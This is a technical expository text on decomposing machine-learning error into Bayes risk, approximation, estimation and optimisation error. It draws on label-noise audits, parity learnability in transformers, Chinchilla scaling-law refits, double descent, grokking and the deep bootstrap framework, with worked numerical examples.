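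When people define the right answers, human "error" is also partly disagreement with other people, and it depends on what each group could see. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) discusses a case in which this produced an impossible result. The CIFAR-10H dataset has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 tiny photographs. The Bayes risk estimated from these labels, for telling animals from other things, is higher than the 0.05% test error of a vision transformer. The CIFAR-10H labellers saw only the shrunken images, while the original labels came largely from internet searches for full-size ones, so the labellers were uncertain about pictures whose recorded labels were not in doubt.

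### Estimating Bayes risk from data

The estimate in that case starts from the probability η that an input belongs to the positive class. The best classifier gets that input wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η), and the Bayes risk is the average of this over all inputs. A photograph that 45 of 50 people label "animal" contributes an error of 0.1 to the average. Ushio and colleagues prove that using 50 labels in place of the true probability biases the estimate by less than 0.003 for this dataset, where the earlier guarantee allowed a bias of up to 0.557. Their guarantee applies only if the labels come from the right labelling process.

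When they do not, Ushio and colleagues show that calibration alone is not enough to correct the estimate. Calibration adjusts the probabilities so that, for example, 80% of the inputs rated 0.8 really are positive. If two equally common classes never overlap, the Bayes risk is zero, yet assigning 0.5 to every input is perfectly calibrated and gives an estimate of 50%. They also prove that the estimates from one method, isotonic calibration, converge to the true Bayes risk as the sample grows, provided the original probabilities rank the inputs correctly.

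Most datasets have only one label per input, so noise estimators typically check whether neighbouring inputs have different labels. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) compared several estimators in simulations where the true error rate was known, and found nearest-neighbour estimators the most accurate. These still needed at least 1,000 examples per class to bring the 95% range of their errors under 5 percentage points, and 2,500 per class with just four input features. A photograph has thousands of features, and a range of nearly 5 points is too wide to show whether a training error of 2% is noise.

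Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built invented worlds in *ProbabilityBench* where the exact Bayes risk is known, including one about accepting papers and one about companies defaulting on debt. Nearest-neighbour methods give a lower and an upper limit on this risk, but both were often above the true value, even with 4,000 examples, and the mismatch was worst where the true risk was low. Overestimates make avoidable errors look unavoidable. The classifiers that Dai and colleagues trained also fell furthest short of the best possible accuracy in these low-noise settings.

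Estimators of irreducible error can also disagree on real data. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines GoEmotions, a set of short comments labelled by emotion, and concludes that at least about a third of models' error there is irreducible. For a model with an error of 0.382, one estimator puts the irreducible share at 39% and another at essentially 100%. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) argues that such estimates are useful because further training or a larger model is unlikely to help if a model is already close to the optimum. The GoEmotions model is close to the optimum only according to the second estimator.

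### Checking the labels

Relabelling a sample of examples is a more direct check. In Ng's example, mislabelled held-out images account for 0.6 percentage points of error, which hardly matters when the total error is 10% but makes up 30% of it once the team has reduced the total to 2%. He advises checking the labels of examples the model got right as well as those it got wrong, since a model and a labeller can make the same mistake.

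Recent audits suggest that labelling mistakes can be far more common than that. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the ImageNet validation set and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images also show objects from several classes, although the original scheme allows only one label per image. The new labels raised measured accuracy by up to 1.2% for supervised models and by 5–6% for multimodal language models. The supervised models plausibly gained less because they had learned some of ImageNet's labelling habits along with its categories. Mistakes that are predictable from the image do not raise the Bayes risk against the original labels, because a predictor can learn to reproduce them.

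Ng's advice to check the successes too is very important on benchmarks built from images that earlier models got wrong, because selecting these images also picks up mislabeled ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that accepting corrected answers alongside the original ones raised the best model's accuracy on one such benchmark from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of its errors had been on images with no correct answer on record. But where the rescoring also removed credit for labels that didn't match the image, the gain was only 1.0 point, as the model gained credit for 26% of its errors and lost it for 13% of its successes.

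Checking can be limited to suspicious items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the pattern of many models' answers to flag such items in language-model benchmarks. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

Researchers in word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence, blamed their architectures for a plateau in scores that wrong labels had partly caused. Philippov, Salman and colleagues recount in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) that the best systems scored 79–83% for years, so close together that the architecture appeared to be the limit. They had leading language models relabel the standard training corpus, then retrained three of the older systems on it without changing their design. Scores rose by several points on test sets that the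 relabelling had not touched. When they also built a more modern architecture, it contributed about as much to the improvement as the better labels did, so the older architectures had been only part of the problem.

### Other checks that add information

Before a long training run, engineers often try to fit a few dozen examples perfectly. If they fail, the cause is usually a programming error, a badly chosen step size or a severely limited architecture. Passing the test is no evidence that the class contains a good predictor for the whole population, because, as Ng observes, a learning algorithm can easily memorise two examples even if both labels are wrong.

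A learning curve shows how training error and held-out error change as the training set grows. The team trains separate copies of the model on, say, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 examples. Held-out error normally falls with more data, while training error rises because a larger set is harder to fit. Ng concludes that if training error is already above the target, more data alone will almost certainly not be enough to reach it.

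In the toy problem, when training on n examples runs to the end, the average training error is exactly 1.25(1 − 1/n) and the average held-out error is exactly 1.25(1 + 1/n). With five examples they are 1.00 and 1.50, and with fifty they are 1.225 and 1.275. Both approach 1.25, the risk of the best constant. The curves therefore separate the estimation error, which disappears with more data, from the rest of the error. They do not show that the remaining 1.25 consists of a Bayes risk of 1 and an approximation error of 0.25, so someone looking only at the curves could attribute all of it to noise or all of it to a bad architecture.

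Enlarging the network tests the architecture, but the result can be ambiguous. A larger cat network might lower the 2% training error in all three situations: by fitting photographs that the old architecture could not, by making training easier, or by memorising wrong labels. Longer training might lower it in the last two, so it makes sense to check the labels first. If the training set has 10,000 photographs, the 2% is only 200 mistakes, few enough for people to look at every one, along with a similar number of photographs that the network got right. If the labels are correct, the team can continue the run, then try a larger network if the training error doesn't fall. If the larger network fits the remaining photographs, the smaller one may have been unable to represent the answer, or training may have failed to find it.

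## The assumption that approximation error is negligible

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) describes a neural network whose accuracy never reaches a reasonable level during training. The network may be overfitting, training may be unable to find the best weights, or no setting of the weights may compute the right function. The usual argument rules out the last possibility by assuming that some setting of the weights computes the right function. There are good reasons to make this assumption for neural networks.

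### The case for the assumption

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) states the universal approximation theorem for networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit applies an activation function to its weighted input, and this can be any continuous function that is not a polynomial. For any continuous target function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance ε above zero, some such network stays within ε of the target at every input in the set.

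Zhao illustrates the idea for a target with one input between 0 and 1 and a slope of at most ρ. Each hidden unit acts as a switch that outputs 0 until the input passes a certain point and 1 after that. Multiplying each switch's output by the target's change since the previous switch point and adding the results gives a staircase that follows the target. About ρ/ε steps keep the staircase within ε of the target, and steep continuous activation functions can approximate the switches.

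Approximating a function of one input with a slope of 1 to within 0.1 takes about ten steps. With ten inputs, the same method divides every axis into ten and needs ten billion blocks. Barron's theorem of 1993 shows that networks can avoid this growth for some targets. It applies to functions that do not have too much weight on high frequencies when written as a mixture of waves. A network with k hidden units can approximate such a function with a mean squared error of order 1/k. Ten times as many units therefore reduce the guaranteed error tenfold, whether the function has ten inputs or a thousand.

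Experience also supports this assumption. Large networks can fit almost any training set, even one with random labels, and Dubois and colleagues judged the approximation error of their vision models to be negligible.

### From some network to this network

The universal approximation theorem covers networks of every width, whereas a hypothesis class has one fixed architecture. The theorem guarantees that some network is large enough, but not that the one being used is. Jiao and colleagues point out that the classical results give no approximation rates. The theorem also assumes that the network receives the whole input, so if the cat recogniser's first layer discards too much detail, widening the later layers would not recover it.

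Results that do give sizes can require very large networks. Many of them concern ReLU networks, whose hidden units output their weighted input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Network Approximation in Terms of Intrinsic Parameters*, cite a nearly optimal error of order n^(−2/d) for ReLU networks with n weights, when the target may be any function of d inputs with a bounded slope. At this rate, halving the error takes about 2⁵ = 32 times as many weights with ten inputs, and about 2⁵⁰ times as many with a hundred. Barron's rate avoids this problem only for targets that meet its condition, and even then its constant depends on the target and can grow quickly with the number of inputs.

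These rates describe the hardest target in a family, and a team's target may be much easier. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) criticises the classical bounds because they depend on the target's smoothness and so fail to predict that elementary functions are easy for networks to approximate and more complicated ones are difficult.

Counting adjustable weights can mislead too. Shen and colleagues prove that a fixed ReLU network with three adjustable numbers can approximate every function in a broad family to any accuracy. One of the three numbers stores the target function's values in its digits, and the rest of the network reads them out, so that number must be extremely precise. In a less extreme version, nine adjustable numbers bring the average error below 0.13 for any function of ten inputs with a slope of at most 1. The fixed part of that network has about 3 × 10²³ weights,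 which is too many for anyone to build.

Zero training error is also weak evidence that approximation error is negligible. In the toy problem, the class of constants can fit any single training example exactly, yet its approximation error is 0.25. A large network can fit a million examples exactly. A perfect fit means that some function in the class matches the labels on the sample, but that function may be wrong everywhere else.

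Held-out error is better evidence. The best-in-class predictor's risk is at most that of the returned model, so

Bayes risk + approximation error ≤ population risk of the returned model

Shen and colleagues rely on this relation in their experiments. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, once with all 2.2 million weights free and once with only 89,000 free and the rest fixed at values from earlier training on the digits 0 to 4. The test accuracies were 99.64% and 99.62%, both slightly optimistic because they are the highest reached at any point in training. Even the restricted class therefore contains a predictor with an error of about 0.4% or less, allowing for chance variation in the test set. The relation holds for inputs from P, and the same class may do worse on other inputs.

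The inequality tightly limits the approximation error only when the held-out error is small, such as 0.4%, and then there is little error left to explain. If the held-out error is 30%, the approximation error could be anything from 0 to 30 points.

### Representable, learnable and found

Even a class that contains the answer may not help a learner. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- **The function is representable.** Some setting of the network's weights computes it or comes close.
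- **It is learnable from a feasible number of examples.** Some method could recover it from those examples, however long the computation takes.
- **Gradient training finds it.** The method that the team actually uses gets there in a reasonable time.

Only the first claim concerns approximation error. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, prove that the second can fail badly even when the first holds. They consider functions of d inputs that ReLU networks with n weights can approximate to within n^(−α), for every n. When α is large, small networks are enough; with α = 2, for example, a hundred weights bring the error to 0.0001. The learner receives the function's exact values at m points and may use any algorithm. Grohs and Voigtlaender ask how fast the learner's guaranteed error can fall as m grows.

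The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of coefficients for polynomials, but for networks it can grow far faster than the number of weights. If the error has to be small at every input, it can fall no faster than m^(−1/d) with m samples and d input variables, however large α is. Reducing the error tenfold therefore eventually takes at least 10^d times as many samples, or ten billion times as many for ten input variables. This is because a small network can compute a function that is zero except for a narrow spike, and samples that all miss the spike are identical to samples of the zero function.

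This difference between what networks can approximate and what can be recovered from samples is called the theory-to-practice gap. It is less severe for root-mean-square error, which a narrow spike barely raises. For this error, the 2021 result capped the exponent of m at 3/2. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) lowered the cap to 1/2 + 1/d. With a hundred inputs, reducing the error tenfold takes at least 91 times as many samples under the new cap, compared with about five times under the old one. Some methods nearly reach an exponent of 1/2 when α is large, but they may be too slow to run.

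The samples in these theorems contain no noise and the networks can be any size, so neither Bayes risk nor approximation error causes the failure. But the theorems describe the worst function in the family, and they assume nothing about the target except that networks approximate it well. Real targets may have further structure that training favours. A given network may therefore still learn well despite the gap, but a good approximation theorem is not enough to show that it will.

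### Parity

The first two claims hold for parity, but the third often fails. The parity of a string of zeros and ones is whether the number of ones is odd or even. In the usual learning problem, the label is the parity of some unknown subset of the bits. Each labelled string then gives a linear equation modulo 2 for which bits belong to the subset. Slightly more than n random labelled strings of n bits usually determine the subset, and a computer can solve the equations quickly.

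Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, needs more than one layer to represent parity on long strings. They also prove that two layers can be enough, and that four are enough under realistic design constraints. Their proof for one layer uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits whose flipping would change the output, averaged over all strings. The parity of n bits has average sensitivity n, the highest possible value, while the average sensitivity of a function that a one-layer transformer computes grows roughly like √n at most. The assumption that approximation error is negligible is therefore false for parity with one layer and true with four.

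Yet sufficiently deep transformers still struggle to learn parity on long inputs with SGD, as *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) recounts. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offers an explanation. It proves that if a transformer's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length, then on long inputs even a tiny random change to its weights substantially alters its outputs. The weight settings that compute parity are therefore surrounded by poor ones.

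Hahn and Rofin tested this on strings of 4 to 30 bits with four functions: parity, majority (whether more than half the bits are ones), the first bit, and the mean of the bits. For each trained transformer they measured sharpness, or how much small random changes to the weights alter the output. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity and was orders of magnitude lower for the other functions. In parity runs with 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. They discarded runs that did not converge, so these figures describe only the solutions that training reached. Their theorem concerns the shape of the loss for very long inputs, and does not prove that gradient descent must fail.

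As a remedy, Hahn and Rofin studied a scratchpad, in which the transformer writes down the running parity after each bit. Each step then depends only on one new bit and the previous result, and sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. They also note that recurrent networks, an older architecture that processes a string one element at a time, learn parity easily. A team following the usual argument would reason, correctly, that the class can represent parity, and would therefore train longer or collect more data. Changing the architecture or adding a scratchpad would probably help more.

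Earlier theorems showed that every method of a certain kind, including gradient training, fails on some parity, but they did not explain why a particular parity, such as the parity of all the bits, is hard to learn. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that ReLU networks with one hidden layer fail to learn any fixed parity over enough bits when trained by gradient descent with small random perturbations.

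*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) traces the difficulty to the range of functions the class can represent. ReLU networks whose width grows in proportion to n can represent every parity, so the class always contains a target that gradient descent cannot learn in a polynomial number of steps. Enlarging a class to remove approximation error can therefore add functions that training cannot find. Most targets may still be easy to learn, and the proof covers full-batch gradient descent but not SGD.

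A hardness theorem for one version of a problem does not mean that ordinary training on another version will fail. *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) gives a hardness result for majority, but Hahn and Rofin's transformers learned majority with low sharpness.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive an upper bound on error for an idealised learner that finds a perfect fit with small weights and low sharpness. For parity, the bound grows linearly with string length if the model writes out intermediate steps, and exponentially if it does not. They offer such results as an explanation of why representable functions may not be learnable, but a large upper bound does not prove that the error is large. Their bounds can also be very loose. For a sum of ten two-bit parities on 20-bit strings, the bound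 becomes informative at 8,192 examples if they measure one of its terms, and at about two billion if they derive every term.

### Estimating approximation error with a scaling law

For language models, researchers can estimate approximation error by training models of many sizes. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, or weights. The training sets ranged from 5 to 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model predicts the next token, and its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. They fitted the final losses with the formula

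L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five symbols are constants to estimate.

The formula comes from a risk decomposition. Let f* be the Bayes predictor, f_N the best transformer with N parameters, and f_(N,D) the model produced by one pass over D tokens. Then

L(f_(N,D)) = L(f*) + [L(f_N) − L(f*)] + [L(f_(N,D)) − L(f_N)]

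The first term is the Bayes risk, which for text is its entropy, and the first bracket is the approximation error. The second bracket combines the estimation and optimisation errors, because the equation does not include the empirical risk minimiser. The equation is an identity, but the formula also requires the first bracket to be a power of N alone and the second a power of D alone.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the runs, using losses recovered from the colours in a published plot. The table compares the two sets of constants and applies them to Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their conclusions. In the refit, for example, 70 billion to the power 0.3478 is about 5,915, and dividing 482.01 by this gives 0.081.

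| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Chinchilla: Bayes risk, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Chinchilla: approximation error, A/N^α | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Chinchilla: estimation plus optimisation error, B/D^β | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Chinchilla: predicted loss | 1.921 | 1.974 |

(Because of rounding, the totals differ by 0.001 from the sum of their parts.)

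In the refit, approximation error makes up 52% of the excess risk, but only 4% of the total loss, because most of the loss is Bayes risk, which no model can remove. The approximation error of 0.08 is hardly negligible, since it means that the best 70-billion-parameter transformer would give the actual next token about 8% less probability than the Bayes predictor would, on a geometric average. It also shrinks slowly, and halving it takes about seven times as many parameters.

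The original fit predicts a larger gain from adding data than from adding parameters. In that fit, the data term accounts for 63% of Chinchilla's excess risk. Doubling the tokens is predicted to lower the loss by 0.025, and doubling the parameters, which takes about the same amount of computation, by 0.018. In the refit, each lowers the loss by about 0.017.

The original constants were off because the program that fitted the curve averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit, so the fit had its own optimisation error. Stopping early also made the published confidence intervals so narrow that, by Besiroglu and colleagues' calculation, obtaining them would have required about 600,000 training runs. The paper's main text also rounded β to 0.28. With all the constants rounded as published, Chinchilla's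 data term comes to 0.163 instead of 0.142.

### What the fit cannot separate

The refit has substantial uncertainty too. The standard error of E is 0.03, while the other two terms are themselves only 0.081 and 0.075 for Chinchilla. Estimating E requires extrapolating to infinitely many parameters and tokens, so the formula can predict the total loss well within the range of the data and still divide it wrongly among the three terms. Besiroglu and colleagues also left out five runs that the formula fitted badly, all with very few tokens per parameter.

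Even if the constants were known exactly, they would not separate optimisation error from approximation and estimation error. Suppose the loss of a trained model with N parameters is always C/N^α above that of the best model of its size, however much data is used. The fit would then give A + C instead of A, counting this optimisation error as approximation error. The last term includes both estimation error and any optimisation error that shrinks with more tokens. With a single pass over the data, more tokens also mean more training steps, so the runs cannot separate these two errors. Separating them would require varying the number of steps and the number of distinct tokens independently.

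E is also ambiguous. If the text contains a parity-like pattern that no transformer in the experiment learned, the pattern adds about the same loss to every run. The fit then includes that loss in E, as if it came from the randomness of language.

The additive form also assumes that the data term does not depend on the network's size, although a larger class typically has a larger estimation error. *Skaling* (2026) instead fits a law in which N and D interact. On one collection of runs, the additive law accounts for 99.5% of the variation in loss and the interacting law for 99.8%. The interacting law's error is about two-thirds lower when extrapolating in model size, though the two laws have nearly equal error on the most distant predictions. Two formulas can thus fit the same losses almost equally well but divide them differently. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, and *Ambiguous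 Fits* (2026) examines it in the estimation of scaling laws. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that the choice of formula, training set-up and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions. It adds that no known procedure guarantees a good fit.

By contrast, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the original advice on how to divide a computing budget between parameters and tokens is robust. The two findings are compatible because the advice doesn't depend on splitting the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues also derived it by training models of different sizes on the same computing budget and seeing which had the lowest loss. That method and a similar one both indicated that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, and the refit gives the same result. Splitting a model's error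 into parts does require a value for E, and the two fits' values differ by 0.124, which is more than the refit's estimate of Chinchilla's approximation error.

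## Whether optimisation and generalisation can be separated

When a network reaches zero training error, no member of the class can fit the sample better, so the empirical optimisation gap is zero. The usual argument is that any remaining error is a failure to generalise. But many weight settings may reach zero training error, and Brown and Ali point out that these empirical risk minimisers may differ in population risk. Training ends at one of them, and which one it is affects only the errors on new data.

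### Exact fits to a single example

A linear model with two weights is enough to show the problem. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is x₁, without noise, so the Bayes risk and the approximation error are both zero. The training set has one example, with inputs (2, 1) and outcome 2.

The model fits this example exactly, with zero training error, at every point on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. The population risk under squared error is (w₁ − 1)² + w₂², which equals 5(w₁ − 1)² on this line. The minimum-norm solution, which is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, is (0.8, 0.4), and its risk is 0.2. The weights (0, 2) also fit the example exactly but have a risk of 5, and the risk grows without limit further along the line.

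The starting point determines which solution gradient descent reaches. Each step changes the weights by a multiple of the training input, (2, 1), so a run that starts at (0, 0) can reach only multiples of (2, 1). The only such multiple on the line is the minimum-norm solution. A run that starts at (−1, 0) ends at (0.6, 0.8), with a risk of 0.8. Implicit bias is a training method's tendency to reach certain solutions rather than others with the same training error.

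Suppose the run returns (0.8, 0.4). The split of its excess risk then depends on which minimiser the analyst uses as the reference:

| Reference minimiser | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (0, 2) | 5 | −4.8 | 0.2 |

When several minimisers tie on the training data, an analyst can remove the ambiguity by always using the one to which the run converges. The optimisation error of a converged run is then zero by definition, but its estimation error depends on the training method as well as the class and the sample. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) instead counts tie-breaking among minimisers as part of optimisation. On that view, optimisation can cause test error even when the empirical optimisation gap is zero.

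The minimum-norm solution is not always the better one. If the true outcome were 2x₂ instead of x₁, (0, 2) would be perfect and the minimum-norm solution would have a risk of 3.2. The training example would be the same under either rule, so we cannot tell from it which is true. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related objection to recent explanations of why networks that fit their data perfectly still predict well. Classical theory proves that a sufficiently restricted class of functions generalises. The recent explanations rely instead on a preference for simple individual functions, such as those with a small norm, and no theorem connects that kind of simplicity with low error in general.

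There is also evidence that a small norm is a poor predictor of test error. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) fitted a linear model on transformed inputs exactly to a set of handwritten digits, choosing the solution with the smallest norm. Its test error was 1.2%. Passing the images through a set of filters first halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

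### Random labels

The same paper is best known for an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of the 50,000 training images with random ones, then trained ordinary networks on the relabelled images without changing the training settings. The table shows two networks of similar size, with 1.6 and 1.7 million weights, trained without explicit regularisation.

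| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (a small Inception) | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Convolutional (a small Inception) | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing would give a test accuracy of 10%. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

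Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random-label experiment counts against the idea that networks do well on real data because training reaches only a small part of their class. A small class could not fit random labels, so training error would have been high. Explicit regularisation does not explain the good results either. The convolutional network reached 85.75% test accuracy without random cropping or weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and adding both raised it to 89.05%.

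All four runs in the table have zero training error, so by the usual argument the problem is always generalisation and the remedy is more data. More data can't help with the random labels, because if new images are also labelled at random, no predictor can have an error below 90%, and essentially the whole generalisation gap is Bayes risk. With the true labels, more data might help the fully connected network, but so would a different architecture, since the convolutional network's error is 33 percentage points lower after training on the same images. A team that looked only at training error would have no reason to change the architecture.

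Zero training error is also no evidence that the labels are clean. When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that if the training error is zero, the generalisation gap equals the population risk, so it cannot be smaller than the Bayes risk, however large the sample.

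### Double descent

In the classical account, test error falls and then rises as the class grows, as it did with Bach's polynomials. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount how Belkin and colleagues found a different pattern in 2019, in experiments with neural networks, decision trees and ensembles. Test error rose until the class was just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, a point called the interpolation threshold. It then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Researchers later found examples of this "double descent" in decades-old work.

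Linear regression shows how the peak arises. Let the outcome be x₁ plus noise of variance 1, and give the model p inputs, of which only x₁ is useful. All the inputs are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The model fits 20 examples by least squares and takes the minimum-norm solution when several fit exactly. Averaged over training samples, its population risk is

- 1 + p/(19 − p) for up to 18 inputs, and
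- 1 + (1 − 20/p) + 20/(p − 21) for 22 or more.

Between these ranges the average is infinite.

| Inputs, p | Average training error | Average population risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.11 |
| 18 | 0.10 | 19.00 |
| 22 | 0 | 21.09 |
| 40 | 0 | 2.55 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.05 |

In every row the Bayes risk is 1, and the approximation error and the empirical optimisation gap are both zero. With the minimum-norm solution as the reference, all risk above 1 is estimation error. This error rises as the class grows towards the threshold and falls afterwards. Near the threshold the model has barely enough weights to fit the noise and must make some of them extreme to do so, whereas with many more weights it can fit the same noise with small changes to each.

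In this example, the model is still poor after the second descent. With 100 inputs, its risk is slightly above 2, the risk of always predicting 0, and much higher than that of a model with x₁ alone. The extra inputs here don't help to represent the target, but extra units in a neural network may.

More data can increase the risk. Suppose the model has 40 inputs, and the team responds to the large generalisation gap by increasing the training set from 20 examples to 38. The training error stays at zero, but the average risk rises from 2.55 to 39.05 because the sample size is now close to the number of weights. With 80 examples, the risk falls to 2.03. A team that stopped at 38 might wrongly conclude that a lack of data was not the problem. A penalty on large weights would reduce this peak in risk.

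Some statisticians dispute that double descent breaks the classical pattern. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that when Curth and colleagues (2023) measured the size of the class by an effective number of parameters for several of the methods, the error curve returned to the classical U shape. The 2023 analysis did not cover deep learning.

### Grokking

A model can also improve on new data long after it has fitted its training data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes networks trained on small datasets generated by algorithms, where accuracy on held-out examples sometimes rose from chance to perfect well after the network had overfitted the training set. Smaller training sets required more optimisation before this happened.

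The two-weight model can behave in a similar way. Suppose the true outcome is x₁ and training starts with weights (0, 2), which already fit the example. Plain gradient descent would stay there, since the gradient is zero. With a little weight decay, the weights move slowly along the line of exact fits towards the minimum-norm solution. The population risk falls from 5 to about 0.2 while the training error stays close to zero. This takes longer when the penalty is smaller. But if the true outcome is 2x₂, the same training raises the risk from 0 to about 3.2.

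*Omnigrok* (2022) attributes grokking to a mismatch in how the training loss and the test loss depend on the weights, with many large-weight solutions fitting the training data but not the test data. It also reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though the effect was weaker there and required a slightly unusual set-up.

A more recent theory divides the error in a way that allows for the delay. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, partition the input space into cells, one around each training input. They bound the population error by three times the sum of these terms, each an average squared distance:

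- **Data error** is the distance between a training label and the true function across its cell.
- **Optimisation error** is the distance between the network's output at a training input and the label there.
- **Prediction variation error** measures how much the network's output changes within a cell.

The optimisation error can become small long before the prediction variation error does. Wang and colleagues prove that generalisation can still improve later if training stays near the exact fits for long enough and the architecture meets certain conditions. Their result covers a broad family of networks trained on squared error by full-batch gradient descent with weight decay. These conditions are sufficient for delayed generalisation, but other mechanisms may also cause it.

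In all these cases, zero training error would not mean that optimisation was finished. Longer training, the standard remedy for failed optimisation, closes the generalisation gap. In the two-weight example, if the minimum-norm solution is the reference, the starting point (0, 2) has an optimisation error of 4.8 but an empirical optimisation gap of 0. Only held-out error can show whether further training is helping, and even that may not improve during the long plateau before grokking.

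### Comparing with a model trained on fresh data

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, object that once training error is zero, splitting test error into training error and generalisation gap achieves nothing, since the gap is then the whole test error. They propose a different comparison. Alongside the ordinary model, which sees the same examples many times, they train a second copy with the same architecture, settings and number of steps, but with new examples at every step. Then

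test error = test error of the fresh-data model + bootstrap error

where the bootstrap error is the difference between the two models' test errors. This is an identity too, and it requires neither a best-in-class predictor nor an empirical risk minimiser. Dubois and colleagues' version with an algorithmic error also puts the algorithm before the sample, but it gives the algorithm unlimited data without fixing the number of steps.

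The experiment needed far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so Nakkiran and colleagues generated six million similar ones with a diffusion model and labelled them using a classifier with 98.5% accuracy. The ordinary models trained on 50,000 of these images for 100 passes, and the fresh-data models trained on five million for a single pass. Both runs stopped if the ordinary model's training error fell below 1%, because after that point the ordinary model would hardly change while the fresh-data model continued to improve.

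The two models usually had similar test errors, although one was trained on a hundred times as many different images. Among 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures, with between 70,000 and 5.5 million weights, the difference in soft-error was often within 3%. Soft-error is one minus the probability the network gives to the correct class.

The convolutional network D-CONV has 6.6 million weights. Its fully connected counterpart D-FC has 1.17 billion and can represent every function that D-CONV can, so its approximation error is no larger. Both came close to zero training error on 50,000 images, but D-CONV did much better on new ones. In the bootstrap comparison, D-FC also did worse when trained on fresh data, by nearly the same amount. The difference is therefore almost entirely in how fast the two networks learn from new examples, although the usual explanation would be that D-FC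 fails to generalise.

In these experiments, more training data shrank the bootstrap error, but its larger effect was that the ordinary model took longer to fit its training set and kept improving during that time. Data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images, worked similarly for one standard network. It hardly changed the fresh-data run but prolonged the ordinary one. On this account, a technique that makes the training set harder to fit can produce a better final model because the model keeps improving for longer.

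The bootstrap error is not always small. Nakkiran and colleagues found larger values with small samples and without data augmentation. It can also be large in ordinary linear regression, and when test error rises and then falls again during training. In an example with 1,000 inputs and 20 training examples, the fresh-data model did much better than the ordinary one. Even where the two models had similar soft-error, their test losses could differ greatly, because training to convergence made the ordinary model overconfident.

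Using soft-error also hides a difference in ordinary error that matters in practice. Suppose there are two classes and a random 10% of the labels are wrong. With enough fresh data, a classifier approaches the Bayes predictor, whose error is 10%. Nakkiran and colleagues expect a large interpolating network to reproduce the noise instead, giving the less likely label about 10% of the time. Its error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. A fresh-data model that gives the likelier label a probability of 0.9 also has a soft-error of 18%, so the bootstrap error is zero in soft-error but 8 percentage points in ordinary error.

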